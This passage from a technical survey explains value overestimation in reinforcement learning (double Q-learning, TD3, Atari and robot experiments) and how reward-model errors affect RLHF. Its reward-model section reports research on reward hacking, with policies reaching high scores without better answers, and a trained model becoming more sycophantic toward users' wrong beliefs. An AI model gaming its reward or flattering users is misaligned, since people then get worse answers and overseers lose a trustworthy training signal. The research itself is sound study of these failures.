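If $\gamma$ is close to 1, neighboring values are almost equal. If it is much lower, the goal's reward is discounted to almost nothing at the start of the path. The best compromise is $\gamma = (L-2)/(L-1)$. For $L = 60$ this is 0.983, which makes the left side 0.00629. With five actions, $c = 2\varepsilon/3$, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.00943, less than 1 percent of the goal's reward. Their table gives limits on $\varepsilon$ of about 0.065 for a path of length 10 and 0.00055 for length 1,000.

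Under these conditions, Thrun and Schwartz expect learning to fail on average, but they do not prove that every run will fail. They also assume that errors are independent, which they acknowledge is generally not true of networks. In their simulated robot task, learning failed completely at a discount factor of 0.98, and one type of network often produced values more than 10 above their targets, although no reward exceeded 1. These high values are better evidence of overestimation than the failure at 0.98, because changing the discount factor also changes the learning problem in other ways.

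Each gradient descent update moves a network only part of the way to its target. Duan, Guan and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic*, found that the upward bias after one small update is roughly the product of the target's bias, the learning rate and the squared length of the network's gradient. A lower learning rate therefore makes the bias grow more slowly, but the bias is still upward.

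### A bound for any kind of error

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, removed the assumptions about where the errors come from. Let a state have $m \ge 2$ actions, all with the same optimal value $V^*(s)$. Suppose the errors $e_a$ in their estimates sum to zero and have a mean square of $C > 0$. Then

$$\max_a \hat Q(s,a) \;\ge\; V^*(s) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

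To prove the bound, let $B$ be the largest error. The errors sum to zero and none exceeds $B$, so none is below $-(m-1)B$. Both factors in $(B - e_a)\big(e_a + (m-1)B\big)$ are therefore at least zero for every action. When these products are summed over all actions, the terms linear in $e_a$ cancel, leaving $m(m-1)B^2 - mC \ge 0$, which gives the bound.

With five actions and $C = 0.04$, the maximum must be at least 0.1 too high. It is exactly 0.1 too high if four estimates are 0.1 above the truth and the fifth is 0.4 below it. Unlike Thrun and Schwartz's lemma, which gives an average over random errors, this result holds for every set of estimates that meets the conditions. The errors can be correlated, and they can come from random rewards, an inflexible network or outdated values.

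The bound falls as the number of actions rises, but only because it describes the pattern of errors that produces the least overestimation. More typically, as van Hasselt and colleagues note, overestimation increases with the number of actions. The condition that the errors sum to zero matters more, because if a critic's estimates in a state are too low on average, the highest of them can be correct or even too low.

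The bias described by the theorem need not be permanent. Q-learning converges to the optimal values if it uses a lookup table, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and reduces its learning rates suitably. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) proves separate upper bounds on positive and negative errors when the learning rate is constant. The bound on positive errors can shrink more slowly because overestimating any action can make a state's highest estimate too high, while that estimate can be too low only if the best action is underestimated. Because these are only upper bounds, they do not prove that positive errors last longer in every run.

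### Separating selection from evaluation

The ordinary maximum uses the same errors twice, once to pick an action and once to value it. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) splits these jobs between two value functions, $\hat Q^A$ and $\hat Q^B$. Each new experience updates only one of them, which the learner picks at random. To update $\hat Q^A$, the learner finds the action that $\hat Q^A$ scores highest in the next state but uses the other function's value for it:

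$$r + \gamma\, \hat Q^B\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a} \hat Q^A(s',a)\big)$$

If $\hat Q^A$ overestimates an action's value by chance, $\hat Q^B$ does not tend to overestimate it too, because it was trained on different experiences. When the two sets of estimates are independent and unbiased, the value from $\hat Q^B$ is on average the true value of the action selected using $\hat Q^A$. If all the actions are equally good, this is also the true maximum, so the bias disappears in the case where the ordinary maximum is most biased.

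If the actions differ in true value, $\hat Q^A$ sometimes selects a worse one, and the average falls below the true maximum. At the earlier junction, turning right was worth 1.8 and turning left was worth 1. If $\hat Q^A$ picks left one time in ten, the average is $0.9 \times 1.8 + 0.1 \times 1 = 1.72$, which is 0.08 too low.

No method can avoid this kind of trade-off in general. van Hasselt (2013) explains in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* that no estimator of the highest mean is unbiased for every set of normal distributions, and shows that splitting the data can create an underestimate larger than the overestimate it was meant to prevent. Underestimation can also harm the policy. Ren, Zhu and Hu (2021) show in *On The Estimation Bias In Double Q-learning* that with approximate updates, underestimation can create several non-optimal fixed points where learning may settle.

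Double DQN, the version of double Q-learning for deep networks, selects the next action with the current network and estimates its value with the target network. Because the target network is an older copy of the current one, their errors are not independent. Double DQN still improved overall scores on Atari games.

### Why an actor also causes overestimation

DDPG trains its policy network, the actor, by following the critic's slope rather than taking a maximum over a list of actions. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that this can also cause overestimation.

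Their proof compares two updates to the current policy $\pi$. The real update follows the gradient of the critic $\hat Q$ and produces a policy $\pi_c$. A hypothetical update follows the gradient of the true action value $Q^\pi$ and produces $\pi_t$. Normalizing the gradients makes both steps the same length. Averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits, and for small enough steps,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s,\pi_c(s))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s,\pi_t(s))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi_t(s))\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi_c(s))\big]$$

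The first inequality holds because the critic's gradient is the direction in which its score rises fastest. The last holds for the same reason, with the true value in place of the critic's score. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not, on average, underestimate the value of $\pi_t$. Together, the inequalities show that the critic's average score for the updated policy is at least as high as the true value.

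For example, suppose a policy has two parameters and a true value of 10, which the critic estimates correctly. Raising the first parameter adds 1 per unit to the true value, and raising the second adds nothing, but the critic's estimate rises by 1 per unit for either one. A step of length 0.1 along the true gradient changes only the first parameter and raises both the true value and the critic's estimate to 10.1. A step of the same length along the critic's gradient raises each parameter by 0.071, which brings the critic's estimate to 10.141 but the true value to 10.071.

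The proof depends on the middle assumption, and if the critic's estimate is already too low for $\pi_t$, the result does not guarantee overestimation. Without normalized gradients, Fujimoto and colleagues need a stronger condition, that the critic is right on average for all policies along a stretch from $\pi$ toward $\pi_t$. The inequalities also allow the overestimation to be zero, as it is when the critic's slope is correct. $Q^\pi$ is the value of taking the updated policy's action once and then returning to the old policy, so the proof does not directly compare the critic with the updated policy's full return.

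One small step may therefore add very little bias, but the bias can grow over many steps because the actor and critic learn from each other. The actor moves toward an action that the critic overrates. The critic then uses its estimate for that action in its next targets, which passes the error back to earlier states, and the actor follows the new, higher estimates. Real rewards can break this loop when the policy tries the action and the critic learns that it is poor, but the actor may move to another overrated action before the critic has corrected its estimate. For this reason, Fujimoto and colleagues recommend updating the actor less often than the critic.

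Underestimates spread less easily, since the actor avoids actions that look bad. They use this to argue for taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as their TD3 algorithm does, even though this can cause underestimation. If the two critics' errors are independent and uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the lower estimate for a fixed action is on average $\varepsilon/3$ too low. The actor may then try a good but underrated action too rarely, as with the right turn at the junction.

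### Overestimation and deliberate optimism

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is an exploration technique that deliberately overestimates the value of rarely tried actions so that the learner tries them. For instance, it may add a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ to the value of an action tried $N$ times. This bonus falls from 1 after the first attempt to 0.01 after 10,000.

Overestimation from the maximum can persist long after such a bonus would have faded. In van Hasselt's 2010 roulette example, a player can walk away with nothing or choose among 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average. Each bet leads back to the same table, so the inflated maximum enters the next target. After 100,000 rounds that each updated every action, the Q-learning estimates with $\gamma = 0.95$ were between \$22.63 and \$22.67 for every bet. A different learning-rate schedule reduced the estimates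 to about \$9.60. The learned policy keeps gambling because all the bets are overestimated by nearly the same amount, while the value of walking away is still zero.

Acting on overestimated values partly corrects them, because a learner that usually takes the highest-valued action gathers more data about the actions it overestimates. A learner limited to a fixed dataset cannot correct its values this way.

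## What is proved about errors in reward models

Suppose a language model writes 16 answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Each score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the answer's true quality and $X$ is the reward model's error. Suppose also that $V$ and $X$ are independent standard normal variables. The highest of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77, and the score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score averages 2.50. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of that score, and the chosen answer's true quality averages about 1.25.

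The score overstates the gain by a factor of two, which is the optimizer's curse again, but the selected answer is still better on average than one picked at random, which would have an average quality of 0. With 1,000 answers, the average winning score rises to 4.58 and the average true quality to 2.29. Larger errors make selection less efficient but not harmful. If the error's standard deviation is 2, quality makes up only a fifth of the score's variance, and the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an average quality of 0.79.

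These results depend on very large errors being extremely rare and on the size of an error being unrelated to the quality of the answer.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, the chance of an error above $x$ might fall as $1/x^3$ for large $x$, while true quality remains normal. An answer could then score 10 with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or with a quality of 0 and an error of 10. A quality near 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a quality near 0, but an error above 5 is only eight times more likely than an error above 10. So almost all answers with such scores are ordinary answers with huge errors. The average quality is about 0.3 for answers that score above 10 and about 0.03 for those that score above 100. With normal errors, the averages would be about 5 and 50.

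Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then raising the required score eventually brings the average quality of the selected outputs back to what it was without selection. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

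A KL penalty may not help, because a policy can raise its average score a lot while hardly changing. Suppose scores have the same $1/x^3$ tail, and the policy raises the frequency of answers scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100. Its average score rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead writes answers scoring above one million once in 100,000 attempts, the average also rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the average could rise by at most 0.55 at the first divergence and 0.024 at the second.

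Kwa and colleagues proved that when the score distribution is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score, however high, while diverging arbitrarily little from the original policy. If true quality has a light tail, such a small divergence can barely change its average. The policy can therefore score arbitrarily high with almost no improvement in true quality.

Light-tailed errors $X$ that are independent of quality $V$ have a much milder effect. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. Because $X$ is independent of $V$, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ does not change how quality is distributed. The policy therefore gains as much quality as it would from training on the true reward with the same $\beta$, although it moves further from its starting point. In the normal example,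 average quality is $1/\beta$, so weakening the penalty keeps improving the answers. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite and no optimal policy exists.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies with high scores exist, but it doesn't prove that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. They scored 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for adversarial texts and found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. This text was so improbable that writing it 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 to the KL divergence, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so more extreme scores may exist.

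Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the reward model is exact except on answers with quality between −1 and 1, where its error is normal with a variance of 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all the highest scores go to answers in this middle range, because large errors there are much more common than excellent answers. The limiting average quality is 1, the top of the middle range, rather than the 0 given in the paper, but further selection stops helping in either case. Kwa and colleagues suspect that similar dependence explains why, in experiments with simulated human judges, true reward can fall under strong optimization even though the reward models appear light-tailed.

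### Errors that the data do not reveal

As with critics, a small average error over the data does not rule out a large error on the answer the policy chooses. Suppose A is the best answer, and every comparison in a dataset is between A and B except one, which is between A and C. C is one point worse than A, so under the Bradley-Terry model it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the best fit puts C above A, and a policy that picks the highest score picks C and loses a point. The expected loss is at least 0.27, no matter how many comparisons of A and B the developers add. Meanwhile, the average error over the data goes to zero, because the comparison with C makes up a smaller and smaller share of the data.

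*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, in a problem with four possible answers, the fitted reward converges when its errors are weighted by the data, but the policy that maximizes it stays at least 0.1 short of optimal on average at every sample size. In a simulation in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the estimation error also shrinks while the policy's loss stays constant.

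Zhu and colleagues also proved that a pessimistic policy avoids the problem. It judges each choice by the lowest reward still plausible given the data, so a single lucky comparison does not put C first. Its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons, provided the data cover the answers an optimal policy would give. The data need not cover bad answers, because uncertainty about them only lowers their pessimistic scores. The proof assumes that reward is a linear function of known features. For neural networks, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the starting policy can have a similar effect.

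For policies trained with a KL penalty, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a bound that separates error from coverage. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the learned one, and $\pi_h$ and $\pi_r$ the policies that are optimal for each under the penalty. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty, and let $\rho$ be the distribution of the labeled answers. In the notation used here,

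$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \;\le\; \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\rho}(h-r)$$

The coverage factor $C$ is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability in $\rho$, where the policy can be $\pi_r$, $\pi_h$ or the optimal policy for any weighted average of the two rewards.

The simplest example shows how large the coverage factor can get. A model gives a good answer 99 percent of the time and a bad one 1 percent of the time. The true reward is 0 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, but the reward model gives bad answers +1. Its mean squared error on the model's own answers is only 0.04. But with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so it gives bad answers more than 99 percent of the time. If the labels come from the model's ordinary answers, the bound multiplies the variance by about 500.

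Collecting more ordinary answers is an inefficient way to fix a reward model's errors. If $K$ different bad answers have a total probability of $\epsilon$, finding them by sampling from the model takes on the order of $(K/\epsilon)\log K$ labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead label more of the answers that could become common under some reward close to the current one, which takes only about $K \log K$ labels.

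The paper tests this on trivia questions where the user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. The language model initially gave that answer 3.1 percent of the time, and optimizing against a judge that rewards agreement raised the rate to 37.7 percent. Correcting the judge with 256 samples of the model's own answers left the rate above 33 percent, while using 256 samples from the paper's method brought it down to 2.1 percent. The test allowed only two answers per question and used exactly calculated optimal policies, so it isolates the effect of the choice of labels but leaves out the difficulties of training. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which developers usually cannot check.

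### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The bounds so far concern policies that have finished optimizing. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied how a policy changes during training and found that some errors in the reward make the true reward increase faster.

Their basic case has one prompt and a finite set of outputs, each with its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $\pi(y) = e^{\theta_y} / \sum_z e^{\theta_z}$. Raising $\theta_y$ slightly changes the average reward $\bar r = \sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z)$ at the rate

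$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial \theta_y} = \pi(y)\,r(y) - \pi(y)\sum_z \pi(z)\,r(z) = \pi(y)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

Policy gradient with very small steps changes each output's logit at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage. The logit of a common output that is slightly better than average can therefore rise faster than that of a rare output that is much better.

If three outputs have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the average reward is 0.275 and the advantages are −0.275, 0.225 and 0.725. If a reward model wrongly scores the middle output 0, the average falls to 0.05 and that output's advantage becomes negative.

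| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Logit's rate with correct scores | Logit's rate with the middle output scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.50 | 0 | −0.138 | −0.025 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.5 | +0.101 | −0.023 |
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.036 | +0.048 |

With correct scores, the middle output's logit initially rises almost three times as fast as the best one's. The best output still gains some probability at first, because the worst output is losing it. The larger delay comes later, when the middle output reaches a probability of about 84 percent (by numerical integration) before the best one overtakes it. The best output reaches 90 percent after roughly 55 units of training time (the learning rate times the number of steps). With the wrong score for the middle output, the best output reaches 90 percent after about 25 units.

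Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output's starting probability, $p$, is small enough. With correct scores, the time to get close to the best reward is at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$, while with the middle output scored low it is at most on the order of $1/p$. The difference between the two times grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, but their guaranteed ratio grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so making the best output $10^{13}$ times rarer would multiply that ratio by 10. The theorem also requires the worst outputs to have a small total probability. The three-output example does not meet this condition, so it illustrates the mechanism rather than the theorem.

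An error is beneficial in this sense if it gives a low score to a mediocre output that is initially more likely than the best one. An error is harmful if, for example, the middle output is really worth 0 and the reward model gives it 0.5. By the same calculation, the policy then spends a long time producing a worthless output, even though the reward model ranks the best output first and the policy would eventually find it. The more familiar harmful error is to score a bad output above the best one, so that further training leads the policy away from the best output.

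An error in scoring an output is usually benign if the reward model still scores that output below the policy's initial average. Training makes such an output less likely, and because the average score never falls under exact gradient steps, the output's score stays below the average. The exception is an excellent output that wrongly gets a low score, because the policy then does not learn to produce it.

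Errors on very rare outputs can also be benign if training is short enough. In the example where rare bad answers took over the policy, training ran for longer. Shang and colleagues bound how far a policy trained on the wrong reward can drift from one trained on the true reward, but to keep the same bound over longer training, the rare outputs' starting probability must be exponentially smaller. If scores are off by at most 1, guaranteeing that the two policies stay within one percentage point of each other for one unit of time requires a starting probability below about one in a million. For two units, the limit is about one in 24 billion. The bound may be very conservative, but it can't rule out a large drift caused by a rare, overrated answer if training continues long enough.

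The categories also depend on how the policy generalizes. In a neural network, raising the probability of one output affects similar ones. Shang and colleagues model this with linear softmax policies, which give each output a feature vector $\phi(y)$. Each logit then changes at the rate

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\big(r(z) - \bar r\big)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

Suppose all feature vectors have length 1, and those of the middle and best outputs have an inner product of 0.5 with each other and 0 with that of the worst. The best output's probability then initially grows by 9.8 percent per unit of time with correct scores, but by only 4.6 percent if the middle output is scored 0. Scoring the middle output 0 helped when the outputs were unrelated, but here it slows initial progress, because training toward the middle output also moves the policy partway toward the best one. If the inner product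 is negative, attraction to the middle output is even more damaging and can prevent the policy from reaching the best one.

The theory assumes linear softmax policies, a single prompt and exact gradients. Real training estimates the gradient from samples, so it may never encounter a very rare output. Shang and colleagues still found a similar effect when they trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could make the model learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct answers let it learn both. In some other cases with unequal constraints, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so initial probabilities alone do not determine which reward is better. Shang and colleagues also use the theory to design new accuracy measures for reward models.

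### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every output correctly and still work poorly for training. If it scores the three outputs above at 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, the order is right, but every advantage is 1/50 of what it would be with the true rewards. Without a KL penalty, training by policy gradient at the same learning rate takes exactly 50 times as long.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that a policy learns slowly whenever the reward model's scores have low variance across the policy's own outputs. If $v$ is this variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least on the order of $v^{-1/3}$. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one. In the example, the variance falls by a factor of 2,500, which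 makes the bound about 14 times as large.

A higher learning rate or a rescaling of the scores would fix this example. Either fix would be less effective if the reward model gave widely spread scores to answers in general but almost equal scores to those the current policy writes. A benchmark with answers from many models might not detect this problem.

Razin and colleagues show that a reward model's accuracy alone guarantees little about how quickly training improves a policy. They compare two extreme reward models. The first ranks every pair of outputs correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second ranks almost every pair wrongly (with 1,000 possible outputs, its accuracy can be as low as 0.2 percent) but gives one good output a much higher score than the rest. Training then quickly makes that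 output more likely, as long as it was not too rare at the start. The result concerns the time to reach a chosen improvement, not the best policy that training could eventually find.

A reward model that works well for one policy can fail for another. If it singles out one excellent answer, it helps a policy that sometimes writes that answer but gives almost no signal to a policy that practically never does. In best-of-n selection, however, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

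The variance theorem covers language models that generate one token at a time, but the comparisons between reward models assume a separate logit for every output. Both results assume exact gradients and very small steps. The theorem also describes the unnormalized objective, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would cancel the uniform compression in the three-output example.

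Razin and colleagues tested the predictions by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models whose scores were put on a common scale. A larger model, ArmoRM, provided the "true" reward. To create a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11, they compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. Training on this model improved the true reward more slowly than training on learned reward models, which had accuracies of 59 to 66 percent on the policy's own answers and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned models worked better than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward levels off sooner under a learned model and may fall.

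After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, because the comparison included only a few and one had been built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score for every policy, but it did not produce the largest gain in true reward because its accuracy was low.

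The delay that Shang and colleagues found comes from a collapse in variance during training, not from low variance at the start. In the three-output example, the correct scores start with a higher variance (0.087) than the scores that wrongly give the middle output 0 (0.048). Training on the correct scores is slower because the policy moves toward the middle output, after which most of its answers get the same score and little variance remains.

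## Experiments in video games and simulated robots

The theorems about overestimation don't establish how large the bias gets in real networks or how much it harms the policy. To measure both, researchers train two versions of a learner that differ only in how the critic learns. They then compare how far each critic's predictions exceed the returns its policy obtains, and how well the two policies score.

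A correlation between bias and score across training runs is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes the critic and compares the two versions over several random seeds. A hard game can produce both large value errors and low scores. The cause can also run the other way. If a policy gets worse for some unrelated reason, its return falls while the critic's estimates lag behind, which looks like overestimation. Neither explanation can account for a consistent difference between the two versions in the experiment. But the experiment shows only that the change to the critic improved the policy. The change may have worked by reducing the bias, making training more stable, or altering which actions the learner tried.

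### Double DQN on Atari games

In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN with Double DQN on Atari games, training each for 200 million frames per game. The two differed only in their learning target, and both used settings that earlier researchers had tuned for DQN.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN with Double DQN on six games, using six random seeds for each algorithm. At regular intervals during training, the researchers evaluated the agent for 125,000 steps and averaged its value estimates over the states it visited. After training, they ran the best policy for several episodes and averaged the discounted return that followed each visited state. Without bias, the value estimates at the end of training should match this average return. DQN's estimates ended well above it, while Double DQN's were much closer.

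In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's value estimates grew so much that the plots need a logarithmic scale, and its scores dropped just as the estimates began to rise sharply. The timing alone is weak evidence that overestimation harmed the policy, since some other instability could have caused both. The stronger evidence is that training stayed much more stable in both games when only the target changed. The true return comes from the finished policy, so comparing the estimates with it gives the bias at the end of training, not when the scores began to fall.

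In a wider test of 49 games, DQN overestimated in every game, by varying amounts. On a scale where random play scores 0 percent and a human tester 100 percent, the median score was 93.5 percent for DQN and 114.7 percent for Double DQN. The DQN scores came from an earlier publication. Some gains were large, such as from 70 to 180 percent in Asterix, but Double DQN scored lower than DQN in 18 games, including Centipede, where the score fell from 63 to 21 percent. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though it slightly overestimated its returns.

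A second test started each game from positions that a human expert had reached. The median score rose from 47.5 percent with DQN to 88.4 percent with Double DQN, and to 116.7 percent with a tuned Double DQN. The tuned version also copied the target network less often, explored less and used a slightly different output layer, so only the increase from 47.5 to 88.4 percent measures the effect of the new target.

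### Two separately trained value functions

The two networks in Double DQN still share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value functions, as in the original double Q-learning, and used a target network for each to compute the targets. In the main version, the two functions share all the hidden layers of one network and differ only in the output layer. Each function trains on its own random batches from a common store of past experience.

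Nagarajan and colleagues trained this method and Double DQN on 57 Atari games with five seeds each. They measured overestimation as the average predicted value minus the average discounted return, over all state-action pairs in completed evaluation episodes. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 in this calculation because the critics had learned from clipped rewards. Unlike the 2015 measurement, this one compares each critic's predictions with the returns of its own current policy throughout training.

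Double DQN still overestimated values in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where it never scored a point. The new method reduced the final overestimation in 42 of the 57 games, and its average score over all of training was higher than Double DQN's in 47. Its interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs, was 31 percent higher.

The new method updates its network half as often as Double DQN, which could have explained both results. To test this, the researchers doubled the new method's update rate on 11 games. It still overestimated less than Double DQN, though it scored worse than at the lower rate. They also halved Double DQN's update rate on all 57 games, which did not improve its scores.

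Further versions separated the two value functions more fully. One shared only the first, image-processing layers, and another used two entirely separate networks. Overestimation generally fell with each step, often turning into underestimation, but the scores did not keep rising. Compared with Double DQN, the interquartile mean was 32 percent higher with partial sharing and 23 percent higher with separate networks. The average final scores show how much the games differ:

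| Game | Double DQN | Shared hidden layers | Partly shared | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 9,060 | 10,496 | 91,867 | 99,211 |
| Space Invaders | 3,544 | 5,609 | 9,559 | 7,593 |
| Alien | 2,805 | 4,315 | 3,483 | 1,811 |
| H.E.R.O. | 27,156 | 18,282 | 13,710 | 13,596 |

In Space Invaders, overestimation fell at every step from left to right, while the score first rose and then dropped. Across all 57 games, the version with shared hidden layers scored lower than Double DQN in 8 games, and the version with separate networks scored lower than Double DQN in 21.

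Giving each value function its own store of experience reduced overestimation again. When the value functions shared layers, this brought the bias closer to zero but made scores slightly worse, and when they were separate networks, scores became much worse. The paper does not report a correlation between bias and score across games, and Nagarajan and colleagues leave open how the two are related in general. They conclude that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve performance.

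These results don't show that some overestimation is useful, because each step also removed something that could help learning. Separate networks cannot learn common features from both sets of updates, and a learner with its own store trains on only half the data. The harm from either loss could hide a benefit from lower bias.

### How TD3 works

Double DQN's remedy does little to reduce overestimation in actor-critic methods. The actor changes slowly, so the current and target networks give nearly the same values. When Fujimoto and colleagues adapted Double DQN to an actor-critic method, it overestimated about as much as DDPG. Training two separate actor-critic pairs reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it. Their algorithm, TD3, makes three changes to DDPG.

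At each step the robot acts with some added noise and stores the result. The learner then draws 100 stored transitions. For each one, the target actor $\mu'$ proposes an action in the next state, and the learner shifts that action by a small random amount $\epsilon$. Two target critics score the shifted action, and the lower score goes into the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} \hat Q'_i\big(s',\, \mu'(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

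Both critics train toward this same $y$. The random shift smooths the target, so the actor gains less from a narrow peak in the critic's scores that may be an error. After every second critic update, the actor takes one gradient step to raise the first critic's score, and each target network moves 0.5 percent of the way toward its current version. These less frequent updates are the "delayed" in the algorithm's full name, "twin delayed" DDPG.

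Fujimoto and colleagues measured the critic's bias on two simulated walking robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes that started from states in the stored experience and followed the current policy. Over a million training steps, DDPG clearly overestimated returns on both robots. Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates greatly reduced the bias.

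Another experiment on Hopper supports the idea that the actor and critic amplify each other's errors. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates converged whether the target networks followed the critic slowly or copied it at every step. But when the policy was learning from the critic, fast-moving target networks made the estimates diverge.

On seven tasks, TD3's best average returns were the highest of all the algorithms tested or within 0.2 percent of the highest. That comparison cannot show why, because TD3 also used a different network design, learning settings and exploration noise from the original DDPG. The ablations, which add or remove one component at a time, are more informative. These are average returns at the end of training over ten runs:

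| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DDPG | 3,163 | 1,732 | 1,521 | 816 |
| DDPG with TD3's settings | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| The same, plus the minimum | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |
| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
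| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, the minimum accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it alone raised the return almost sevenfold, and removing it from TD3 cut the return by four-fifths. On HalfCheetah, the minimum did not help, and more than four-fifths of TD3's advantage over the original DDPG came from the settings. On Hopper, adding the minimum alone did almost nothing, but removing it from the full algorithm nearly halved the return, so it helped only in combination with the other changes.

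*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) reports similar effects and describes a different remedy, a critic that predicts a range of possible returns and discards the highest values before computing its targets. Performance was substantially worse without this step.

### When the minimum is too low

The lower of two noisy estimates can fall below the true value even when both estimates are too high on average. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, worked out the size of the effect for normally distributed errors. If both critics overestimate by $b$ on average, their errors have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the average error of the minimum is

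$$b - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

With $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 3$, the minimum is 0.69 too low on average if the critics' errors are uncorrelated, and 0.46 too high if their correlation is 0.9. Taking the minimum can therefore give estimates that are too low or too high on average, depending on how noisy the critics are and how correlated their errors are.

Saglam and colleagues then compared TD3's value estimates with the average return of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The critics overestimated at first and underestimated later. On Ant, the underestimation kept growing as the robot improved, but on some other tasks, including a two-legged walker and a simulated humanoid, it leveled off. Their alternative takes the higher of two critics' estimates, then uses the lower of that value and a third critic's estimate. On 12 tasks, it nearly removed the underestimation and improved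 on TD3's returns, although it used one more critic network than TD3.

Taking the minimum of its two value estimates helped TD3 most on the Ant task, even though the resulting estimates were much too low. This fits Fujimoto and colleagues' argument that underestimates spread less easily than overestimates.

Correcting underestimation does not always help the policy. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) describes experiments with actor networks much smaller than their critics, a combination that led to underestimation. Several ways of regularizing the critic, including normalizing a hidden layer and periodically resetting the output layer, reduced the bias but hardly improved performance.

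### Overfitting, lost plasticity and divergence

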